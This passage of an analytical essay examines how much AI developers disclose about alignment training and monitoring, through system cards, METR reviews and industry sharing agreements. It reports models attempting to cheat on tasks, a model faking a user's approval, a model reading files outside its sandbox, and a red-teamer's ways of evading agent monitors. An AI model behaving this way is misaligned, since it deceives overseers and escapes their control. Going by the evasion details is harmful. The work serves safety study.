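The tests of success are harder to classify. To measure cheating, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read samples from every step of training. Opus looked for episodes in which the model sought answers or hidden tests outside the task's materials, and assessed whether the attempt earned any reward. In one large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 had a rewarded cheating rate of about 0.06 percent, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. Attempts were far more common, occurring in roughly 20 to 28 percent of episodes for all the models compared on shared environments.

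An engineer at another company could write a similar judge from this description. But Anthropic warns that the rate of attempts depends heavily on the environments, and declines to compare models trained on different ones. Comparisons with a competitor's models are ruled out for the same reason.

The passage on grader awareness, meaning a model's reasoning about how a grader will score it, comes closer to what another developer would need to reproduce the measurement. Anthropic names the rating model, again Opus 4.8, and explains that it receives the full transcript, a description of the behaviour and an instruction to ignore cases where the task itself mentions how it will be graded. The researchers also tried handling those excluded cases another way, which did not change the ranking of the categories they were comparing. Grader awareness appeared in about 5 percent of episodes in alignment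 environments at the end of training, and in more than half of episodes in long coding tasks at the start.

These details tell a reader how to count the behaviour. They do not tell a reader how to produce less of it.

### A comparison that would help, applied to a safeguard

The card does include ablation-style comparisons, but for safeguards that Anthropic adds around the model. One tests a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page for an agent to read and obey. Anthropic uses "probes" that inspect what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it. The security company Gray Swan attacked the models with and without these probes, making 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

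The probes reduced the success rate of Gray Swan's newest attacking program by four fifths against Claude Opus 5, from 90.93 to 18.21 percent, but by only about one fifth against Claude Sonnet 5, from 19.47 to 15.76 percent. Because the effect of this kind of safeguard varied so much between two models from the same company, a competitor can't predict from these numbers what probes would do for its own models.

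Part of the difference may come from Anthropic's routing, which sends a request to an older model when a classifier detects a cybersecurity risk. In a test with an earlier version of the attacking program, this happened to 57 percent of the valid requests to Opus 5 and none of those to Sonnet 5. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, because readers would otherwise have attributed the results to the models named in the table.

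The same pages correct a mistake in previous cards. Test runs labelled "without thinking" had let the newest models reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. An outside engineer who tried to match those figures with reasoning switched off could have spent a long time looking for an error in their own setup.

### The November card, OpenAI and Google

Mowshowitz observed that the training summary did not improve in November's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. That card does have sections on reward hacking during training and on impossible tasks, so the company still writes about failures.

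OpenAI publishes its system cards as web pages and revises them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on September 3, and OpenAI revised its alignment section six days later. The revision clarifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training, and how a "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to misbehave, relates to the training and to an incident involving Hugging Face.

This information matters to anyone who wants the same safety effect. If a developer trains a model on situations that resemble its test, a good score may show only that the model has learned to handle those situations. A good score on a test the developer wrote after training is better evidence that the good behaviour extends to other situations. For six days, the card was less clear about which kind of test it described. OpenAI also added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that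 the model is reliable in other settings.

On the same day, OpenAI revised its section on "verbalized metagaming", its name for a model reasoning in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. Anthropic calls much the same behaviour "verbalized grader awareness". To compare the two companies' figures, a reader would have to know whether both count the same cases. For instance, Anthropic excludes tasks that mention a grader, which could change the result considerably.

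In a summary of GPT-6 Astra's safety results, OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Wang and colleagues had to trade one improvement against the other, so other developers would want to know how OpenAI achieved both, but the summary doesn't explain how.

Google divides its disclosures among several documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon updated on October 13, 2026, describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated a model. The company writes them largely for people who build products with Gemini. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised more information than before about training data and intended uses, which it hoped would help developers with downstream work.

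Readers may have to consult more than one card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card refers them to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for more about known limitations and acceptable use. The 3.6 card's own paragraph on limitations mentions that Google has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety". An engineer cannot tell from that statement what Google strengthened or by how much.

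Google DeepMind covers dangerous capabilities in separate reports. In the one for Gemini 3 Pro, the company says it based its scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm on published literature, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff's judgement. It calls the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain. The company is candid about the evidence for its risk estimates, but the report does not give engineers a training method.

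### Page counts

The September card has a little over 210 pages, and the length of its parts shows where the detail goes.

| Part of the September card | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| Training data and process | Less than 1 |
| Monitoring of internal use | 2 |
| Review of training data | 7 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 |
| Model welfare | 27 |
| Tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy | 31 |
| Capabilities | 40 |
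| Alignment assessment as a whole | 49 |

The alignment assessment is 49 pages long, including the seven pages on training data and the two on monitoring. Even if every line of the training passages counted as instructions, those passages would make up about 4 percent of the card. Most of the rest of the card reports what the finished model did in tests.

Anthropic's June system card was its longest, at 319 pages, but *Behold Mythos!* noted that it disclosed little about how Anthropic built the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, so on this point the card was less informative than a shorter predecessor. The analysis also found that the card mentioned some declines in safety without drawing attention to them, under a reassuring headline, and that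 OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 had a comparable problem.

Anthropic can choose to publish exact details. An appendix to the September card devotes four pages to the questions researchers asked Claude in interviews about its welfare, and another developer could ask its own model the same questions. The grader instructions for alignment training might take no more space, so lack of space is a poor explanation for leaving them out.

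### How much of the monitoring an outsider can see

An engineer setting up monitoring would want to know what share of activity a company checks, which model checks it, what that model is told to look for, how often it flags something, and how many flags reach a person. The September card covers monitoring of Anthropic's own use of its models and of reinforcement learning.

| Question | Internal use | Training |
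|---|---|---|
| Share of activity checked | Absent | Partly given: the cheating judge samples every training step |
| Model that does the checking | Absent | Given for cheating and grader awareness: Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What that model is told | Absent | Partly given: a short description |
| How often it raises a flag | Partly given: upper limits | Given for several behaviours |
| Flags that reach a person | Absent | Absent |

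The left-hand column marks only the card's own section on internal monitoring, where Anthropic refers readers to the August risk report for a description of the system. Keeping the description in one place is reasonable, but it means a reader must combine two documents with different dates. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observed that the risk report covers events up to July 15 and called that "quite a while".

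Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 may be slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to distort a user's request when it instructs its helper agents. The company adds that the difference may come from changes to its safeguards and instructions, not from the model. An outsider can't tell which of these is the cause if Anthropic's researchers can't.

The section gives concrete examples. In one, a model satisfied a check that required the user's approval with a quotation the user had never written. Engineers can learn from such cases what behaviour to look for. The flag rates are less helpful because Anthropic gives only upper limits and does not state in the section how many completions it monitored.

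*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study written during a 2026 fellowship, examined whether published figures let outsiders judge how well after-the-fact monitoring works. It found information about such monitoring from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that neither had published enough for outsiders to judge.

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks. Their researchers write transcripts in which an agent does something harmful, feed them to the monitor and count how many it flags. Anthropic publishes that count for the first monitor, but later filters may discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. Anthropic does not report how many synthetic attacks remain flagged after those filters.

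A monitor's published detection rate could be much higher than the share of attacks that people act on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company checks 80 percent of its agents' activity and its first monitor flags 90 percent of the attacks in what it checks. Later filters pass on 70 percent of those, and human reviewers recognize 80 percent of the attacks they see. The company could truthfully publish the 90 percent figure even though people acted on only about 40 percent of all attacks, the product of the four rates.

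OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged as suspicious. GovAI points out that outsiders learn little from this if the employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. In that case, the monitor could flag all the same transcripts and still miss all subtle misbehaviour.

A related example concerns the monitoring of reinforcement learning. In a revised version of a risk document from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its researchers had tested "one key component" of the monitoring system against attacks, not the full system. A reader of the unrevised text could easily have thought the result applied to the full system.

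To close these gaps, the GovAI study recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor for each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends making the synthetic attacks realistic, since a high detection rate on unrealistic ones means little.

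If a company followed all of this advice, a competitor that rebuilt the monitor could compare its results with the company's figures. The competitor would still not know the original monitor's instructions or the score at which it raises a flag.

### Evidence for a claim and instructions for a method

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows the same distinction. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to help it review that argument. In May, METR published its judgement that the report did not adequately support the conclusion.

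Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how the model was used inside the company. METR thought that the survey had too few participants, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

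METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research. A model might speed up AI research substantially well before that point, and the acceleration could contribute to the same danger. By November this was a practical question. Mowshowitz cites a METR report estimating that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerns later models and does not show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6, but it shows why leaving out partial acceleration mattered.

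METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR wrote a second version of its review to account for them. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reaches the same overall judgement, that the report still does not adequately support its conclusion. METR recommends that readers use the original version of the review because it reflects the report as METR first received it. A company can correct a miscounted answer by editing a sentence, but it has to run a new survey to get a larger sample.

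METR had done a similar review in March of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It was more confident in the overall risk assessment because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

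In both reviews, then, the missing material was evidence for a claim. Anthropic could provide it by running a bigger survey with finer answer options and doing further experiments, which would give METR better grounds for agreeing. An engineer at another company would gain very little from this, except perhaps some advice on running a staff survey. The September card has a different kind of gap because it leaves out instructions. If Anthropic published its grader prompts and data mix, engineers could start to rebuild the training, but METR would be no closer to knowing whether the model was speeding up research.

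A conclusion can also be hard to check even when there is plenty of evidence for it. In November's card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher chemical and biological risk threshold, for models that could replace rare experts in developing new weapons. It supported this with trials in which teams of specialists worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Stelling and colleagues had found the same weakness across the industry, with all twelve companies scoring below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.

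The September card also gives nearly complete instructions for one method, but little evidence that it works. Before publishing the card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and access to many of the company's internal chat channels. Anthropic asked the model to find material misrepresentations and important omissions, and let it use helper agents to investigate particular questions. The card prints the main request in full and describes an added instruction not to read about previous reviews of this kind.

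Engineers at another developer could set up the same check with their own model and records, but they could not tell from the card how much to trust the check. One review does not show how often the model would catch a serious omission. To find out, a company would have to plant omissions in several drafts and count how many the model flagged.

The model's review described the draft as accurate and "unusually candid", with reservations about which details were included. An outside tester had reported that Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. Anthropic's staff had grouped this incident internally with two other observations, which the card mentions only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe those two and considered both less concerning than the incident it had reported.

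The request also stated that Anthropic did not want to disclose "competitively sensitive information". The model therefore reviewed the draft against a standard that allowed the company to withhold its methods, and a card could pass that review without supplying any of the details missing from the training table.

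## What companies have shared with each other in private

A company that won't publish its grader instructions could still share them with a few competitors under an agreement. That would help the engineers Cotra has in mind, but not regulators or outside scientists. Cotra writes that a private programme for sharing evidence between companies has "been tried and it's very difficult in practice". The public record contains two such exchanges: a round of tests in 2025 and a continuing agreement among six companies. Three companies were also planning a joint standards body in the autumn of 2026.

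### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results in late August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models because they would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI used a public interface to test the Claude models, so its access was much like a customer's apart from the relaxed safeguards.

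This access let the companies learn a good deal about how each other's models behave. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's system prompt and tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking for an acrostic poem that spelled it out. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on the easier version. In another attempt, Opus 4 recognized the attack in its chain of thought, concluded that it should return an empty answer, and then revealed the password. OpenAI's researchers could see that the answer contradicted the reasoning, but not what in Anthropic's training had allowed this or how to train a model not to do it.

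The same was true of the tests for hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements. An OpenAI engineer who wanted some of Claude's caution would need to know how Anthropic's graders had scored a refusal compared with a wrong answer, and could not learn that from the tests.

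OpenAI's one general lesson about method was that models trained to reason before answering tended to do best, but its own results show that another developer could build little on this. In tests for scheming, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off, and OpenAI's o4-mini, also a reasoning model, did about as badly. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, so the differences between these models came from something more specific than reasoning.

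OpenAI also found that some of its tests did not work well on Anthropic's Claude models. It left out one group of tests because the two companies structure their system and developer messages differently. Another group reused, word for word, conversations that people had found while trying to make particular OpenAI models break their instructions. Claude did well on these, but nobody had searched for conversations that would make Claude fail, so it may have weaknesses that the tests missed. In one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. A developer that uses a competitor's monitor should expect similar problems, since a grader that works well on one company's transcripts can misjudge another's.

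Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* says the two assessments were simultaneous. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic looked for behaviour such as sycophancy, self-preservation and help with misuse, and hoped the exercise would "establish production-ready best practices". No model appeared seriously misaligned. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic would have needed OpenAI's training records to learn why o3 resisted misuse better than the other three.

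It is hard to find anything that either company changed as a result of the exchange. OpenAI writes that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities. It points to improvements in GPT-5, but it had released that model in early August, before the findings came out, and it partly credits a training technique of its own. The clearest gain was in testing, since Anthropic had tried scenarios that OpenAI had not prioritized, including whistleblowing, and OpenAI had reason to re-examine some of its own tests. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and wanted more standard software for running them. Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. Any developer can download Petri, so its release gave others a working method, whereas the two companies had given each other results.

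### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Its members now also include Amazon and Meta. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the group had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define what the agreement would cover and to establish legal protections. It covers information in three categories:

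- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share information about who might attack and how.
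- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. These include helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting autonomously.

The agreement also restricts how a recipient may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including testing models, planning for incidents and strengthening defenses against known attacks. Two of the nine directly concern the practices Cotra's researchers ask about. A recipient may use the information to guide "safety-specific model development practices", for example by generating training data to fix a known gap. It may also use the information to improve systems that detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorized access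 or misuse.

Suppose one member sends another a collection of jailbreaks. The recipient tries them on its own model and finds that some work. It writes a few thousand similar prompts, pairs each with a safe answer, and trains the model on the pairs. It also adds the jailbreaks to the examples it uses to test its monitor. The recipient has improved its alignment training and its monitoring without learning how the sender does either.

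### Where a training recipe would fall

The Forum has published only summaries of the agreement. The table applies the definitions in those summaries to things an engineer might want from a competitor.

| What a company might share | Does it fit one of the three categories? |
|---|---|
| A prompt that gets past a model's refusals | Yes, as a vulnerability |
| Evidence that a model can carry out a cyberattack unaided | Yes, as a capability of concern |
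| A way for a model to avoid being caught by a monitor | Probably, as a weakness |
| A training environment that rewards cheating | Arguably, as a weakness |
| A monitor's instructions, alarm threshold and false-alarm rate | Not as such |
| Grader instructions, data mix and order of training stages | Not as such |

An engineer needs the items in the last two rows to rebuild a method. A recipient could put them to a permitted use if it had them, but they fall outside the categories, which cover problems (vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities). Methods for dealing with those problems appear only in the list of permitted uses.

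The Forum's requirement that shared information "relate to" one of the categories can be read more generously. The design of a monitor for bioweapons research surely relates to the danger of bioweapons, and a company explaining a weakness in its monitor might also have to explain how the monitor works. The Forum's own account suggests that members have shared something like this. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members have shared jailbreak repositories, security vulnerabilities and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum does not say whether these protocols are detailed procedures that another company can follow or general advice.

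The middle rows of the table matter most for the risk of losing control of AI. Most of the Forum's published examples involve a person attacking or misusing a model, although its list of capabilities includes autonomy. None involves a fault with no attacker, such as Google's accidental penalty on the chain of thought. Members could probably discuss that fault under the agreement, because it was a weakness that affected safety.

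### The case for keeping it narrow

The Forum deliberately kept the agreement narrow. It argues that a few well-defined subjects let it bring together the teams working on each problem and give them information they can act on. A vaguer mandate could overwhelm participants with material that has no clear use, and important information could reach nobody because no one is responsible for receiving it. The Forum adds that sharing depends heavily on trust. Companies will stop contributing if they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits, or helping a competitor. They will also hold back if telling a competitor about a problem triggers a duty to report it to the government.

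Companies have good reason to start by sharing jailbreaks. A jailbreak is short, the recipient can test it on its own model within minutes, and its use is fairly easy to restrict to safety work. Alignment training is much harder to restrict, because the same graders and data that make a model behave well can also make it more useful to customers. If a company received a competitor's data mix for safety work only, nobody could easily tell whether its next model had become safer, more popular or both, so the restriction might have little effect.

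Monitoring designs are a better candidate because they do less to improve the product and the Forum could define them as precisely as it has defined threats. It could add them as a fourth category without contradicting its argument. The Forum already plans to develop and distribute a wider range of safety tools, including some that are too sensitive to publish. A shared monitor, with its instructions and a set of planted attacks for testing it, would fit that plan.

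The Forum calls the first year's results promising and reports "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It does not describe any of these improvements, name a company that made one, or say how many items members exchanged. Its most specific result concerns dual-use prompts, questions that a legitimate scientist and an attacker might both ask. The Forum used shared information to develop guidance on how models should respond to such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing the responses. This is the closest to a method of anything it describes, because a developer with the guidance and datasets could decide which answers to train its model to give and then measure whether it had succeeded. The developer would still have to work out the training itself.

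Sceptics note that without the full text of the agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether or how anyone enforces it. Industry groups vary widely in how much they accomplish, so the existence of an agreement is weak evidence that companies share much under it. Better evidence would include the Forum's budget, the number of people at each company who spend time on the exchange, and the number of shared items that led to a change in a model or a monitor. The Forum could publish these figures without revealing any jailbreaks.

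The exchange has so far been open only to Forum members, which also limits its effect. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member. The Forum intends to try it with other companies that build frontier models.

The briefings that the Forum arranged before the agreement took effect may be more useful to engineers than the agreement itself. They covered material its members had published, including several jailbreaks that Anthropic had disclosed and OpenAI's reports on malicious users, and the Forum notified researchers at the other companies. A briefing gives readers of a competitor's document someone to ask, which seemed to matter a great deal in Raff's reproductions. If the Forum held briefings on papers about alignment training or monitoring, an engineer could at least find out which unstated setting mattered, and the company that published the paper would decide how much to reveal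 in response to each question.

### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organization that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modeled the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight.

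The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised the president against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The companies' current plan is modeled on FINRA but lacks an important part of that model, oversight by a federal agency, which the Securities and Exchange Commission provides for FINRA.

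*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, gives the most detailed public description of the planned body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run its own tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who leads METR, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list.

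The work on voluntary commitments is most likely to spread methods. If several companies have promised to monitor the AI agents they use internally, the Authority could require each company's monitor to catch a certain share of planted attacks. Every company could then meet the standard without telling the others how. Or the Authority could specify how to build the monitor, which would require whoever wrote the standard to compare the companies' designs in detail. The reported plans leave open which kind of standard it would set. A performance standard is easier to agree on and gives companies more freedom, but a developer that failed the test would have no help in passing it.

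Companies outside the founding group might learn less than those inside it. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations will probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. The membership rules are undecided. If three companies write the standards together, their engineers will hear the reasons for each requirement and the alternatives that failed, while everyone else will read only the finished text, which is the problem with system cards on a smaller scale. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, a charge that also raises antitrust questions. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organization mainly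 to answer public concern.

A separate agreement at the end of September included some of the absent companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. A competitor would learn how a company's internal controls work only if the company or its auditor shared that information.

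The three companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, there was no public report of a launch, and the companies had not said what powers the Authority would have to enforce its standards. As far as outsiders can tell, it has not yet passed any safety method from one company to another.

### The attempt that Cotra mentions

Cotra does not name the private programme that companies tried, and neither of the known exchanges fits the description well. OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their tests, and OpenAI found most of the work straightforward. The Forum's agreement is private and involves the right companies, but the Forum considers it a success. Cotra may mean this agreement and judge it more harshly than its organizers do, or may mean an attempt that no participant has described publicly.

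The missing details matter to anyone designing a new programme because attempts of this kind can fail for different reasons, which need different remedies. If lawyers blocked this one, a safe harbor (a legal rule that protects such exchanges from liability) might be enough to revive it. If the companies sent one another material too vague to use, they would need to agree in advance on what a usable description contains. If the material was good but engineers had no time to try it, a legal change would not help.

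Some indirect evidence supports Cotra's view that such exchanges are difficult. The Forum needed about a year to settle the terms for sharing jailbreaks and threats, which are much simpler to pass on than a training method. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's attempt to gather information from four companies, which it could not ask to "describe your training process in detail". METR competes with none of them, so a competitor might get even less. The comparison is imperfect because METR wanted to publish what it learned, and engineers talking in confidence could be franker than the companies' lawyers were with METR.

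Companies would also have to be willing to talk to each other. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in a letter to former colleagues that the company's safety standards will have little influence on competitors it has "alienated". EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reports that Zarkesh particularly objected to how Anthropic's chief executive had referred to a major safety disclosure by OpenAI, which he saw as dismissive. The letter is one person's view, and Zarkesh had lost confidence in Anthropic before leaving. But if a company discloses a failure and a competitor's chief executive belittles the disclosure, the disclosing company's engineers have less reason to explain the rest in private.

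## What passes through outside evaluators

Companies may show an outside evaluator material that they would keep from a competitor. If the evaluator publishes what it learned, engineers at other companies can read it without any agreement between the companies. The most extensive example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May 2026 and drew on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

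METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it withstand a company's efforts to find it and shut it down. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports had tested an argument written by Anthropic, but this time METR built the argument itself and needed facts from all four companies to support it.

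### From questionnaire to public report

Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report only after those decisions.

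Cotra, who led the project with Hjalmar Wijk, has described how the questionnaire limited what METR could learn. Each question needed a link to misalignment risk that would be obvious to the company, so METR had to work out its argument before it knew the facts. It could ask whether a model's architecture let it reason in an internal code instead of English, because researchers already worried about that, and all four companies answered no. METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail or look for problems that nobody had thought of yet. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

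Such a questionnaire could not have uncovered the faults in Anthropic's computer-use environments, for example, before the company noticed them, but an outsider with a full description of the environments might have spotted them.

METR's contacts at each company passed the answers up to lawyers and communications staff, and METR received what Cotra calls "a Very Official Response". For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss the material. Once the companies had finished their redactions and the group could talk to other researchers, new considerations came up immediately, long after METR had asked its questions.

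### What the terms kept from readers

A company could silently leave the project for any reason until it approved the release of its information. Approval came after the private report, so a company could read METR's findings about itself and then withdraw. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end but cannot tell whether any others joined and withdrew.

The companies could also redact or anonymize anything non-public about themselves. METR promised to point out a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR states at the top of the report that the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions, except where noted.

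That promise is very useful to a legislator who wants to know how large the risk is, but much less useful to an engineer. If a company removed the explanation of how its monitor ranks suspicious transcripts, METR's risk estimate could stay the same, and METR would then have no reason to mention the gap. METR confirms that companies removed "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, without noting the removals in the text. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

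For the same reason, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

METR writes that the project gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than its previous work with companies. Under some earlier arrangements, it had to submit its evaluation reports to a company for review and approval. The four companies had no right to approve this report. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR says that it stands by its conclusions, but that the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability" and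 future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### What an engineer could learn

A system card covers one company's models, so no card could establish what METR reported about four companies together. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), none of the companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought would have something to read. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training can lead a model to leave things out of its reasoning, as Google's accidental penalty did.

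A fifth developer could learn from this that its competitors still relied on readable reasoning in early 2026, and that doing the same would not by itself put it behind. It would not learn how the four companies keep their graders away from the chain of thought. The word "intentionally" also does not rule out accidents like Google's, and an engineer would want to know which checks catch them.

The most practical information came from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems. He acted as a misaligned model and tried to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. According to METR, he could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but he would have been caught almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. Other developers can learn from this that a monitor should cover an agent's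 planning as well as its actions, because the planning is much harder to disguise.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by a non-profit that gives career advice, describes several of the weaknesses Rein found. The monitoring system did not cover some computing jobs that an agent could start. A simple change of settings could make an agent's traffic look as if it came from other software, which made the monitor much less likely to check it. Anthropic fixed this within a day. Basic jailbreaks also worked on the monitoring model, and explicitly warning it about them did not help.

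An engineer elsewhere can test for each of these weaknesses without seeing Anthropic's code. Knowing that the warning failed is especially useful, because a developer whose monitor had the same weakness would probably try a warning first. System cards rarely include results like this. But Rein's findings do not include the instructions Anthropic's monitor receives or the number of false alarms it raises, so they help more with repairing an existing monitor than with building a new one.

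A member of Anthropic's staff started the collaboration with Rein separately from the questionnaire, and METR included the findings in its report. At least on monitoring, one person with access to the systems produced more that a competitor could use than the questionnaire answers did. Anthropic took a risk that the other companies did not. Rob Wiblin, who presents the video, cautions against concluding that Anthropic is unusually vulnerable, since it was the first to invite an outsider to do this.

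Third, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at one programming task once METR had made the task hard enough. Companies report much lower rates in their own documents. Wiblin attributes the difference to task difficulty, since models cheat most when a task is very hard or impossible. A developer that sees a low rate in its own tests now has a reason to repeat them with harder tasks before trusting the result.

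METR also used misbehaviour reports that companies had given it privately. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Like the incidents in system cards, these give engineers examples of what to look for, but they come from more than one developer.

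METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour but were "of variable quality". An engineer will want to know which company's system was best and why. METR's effort to avoid comparisons makes this harder to find out, though it probably helped persuade four competitors to take part.

### The Hugging Face investigation

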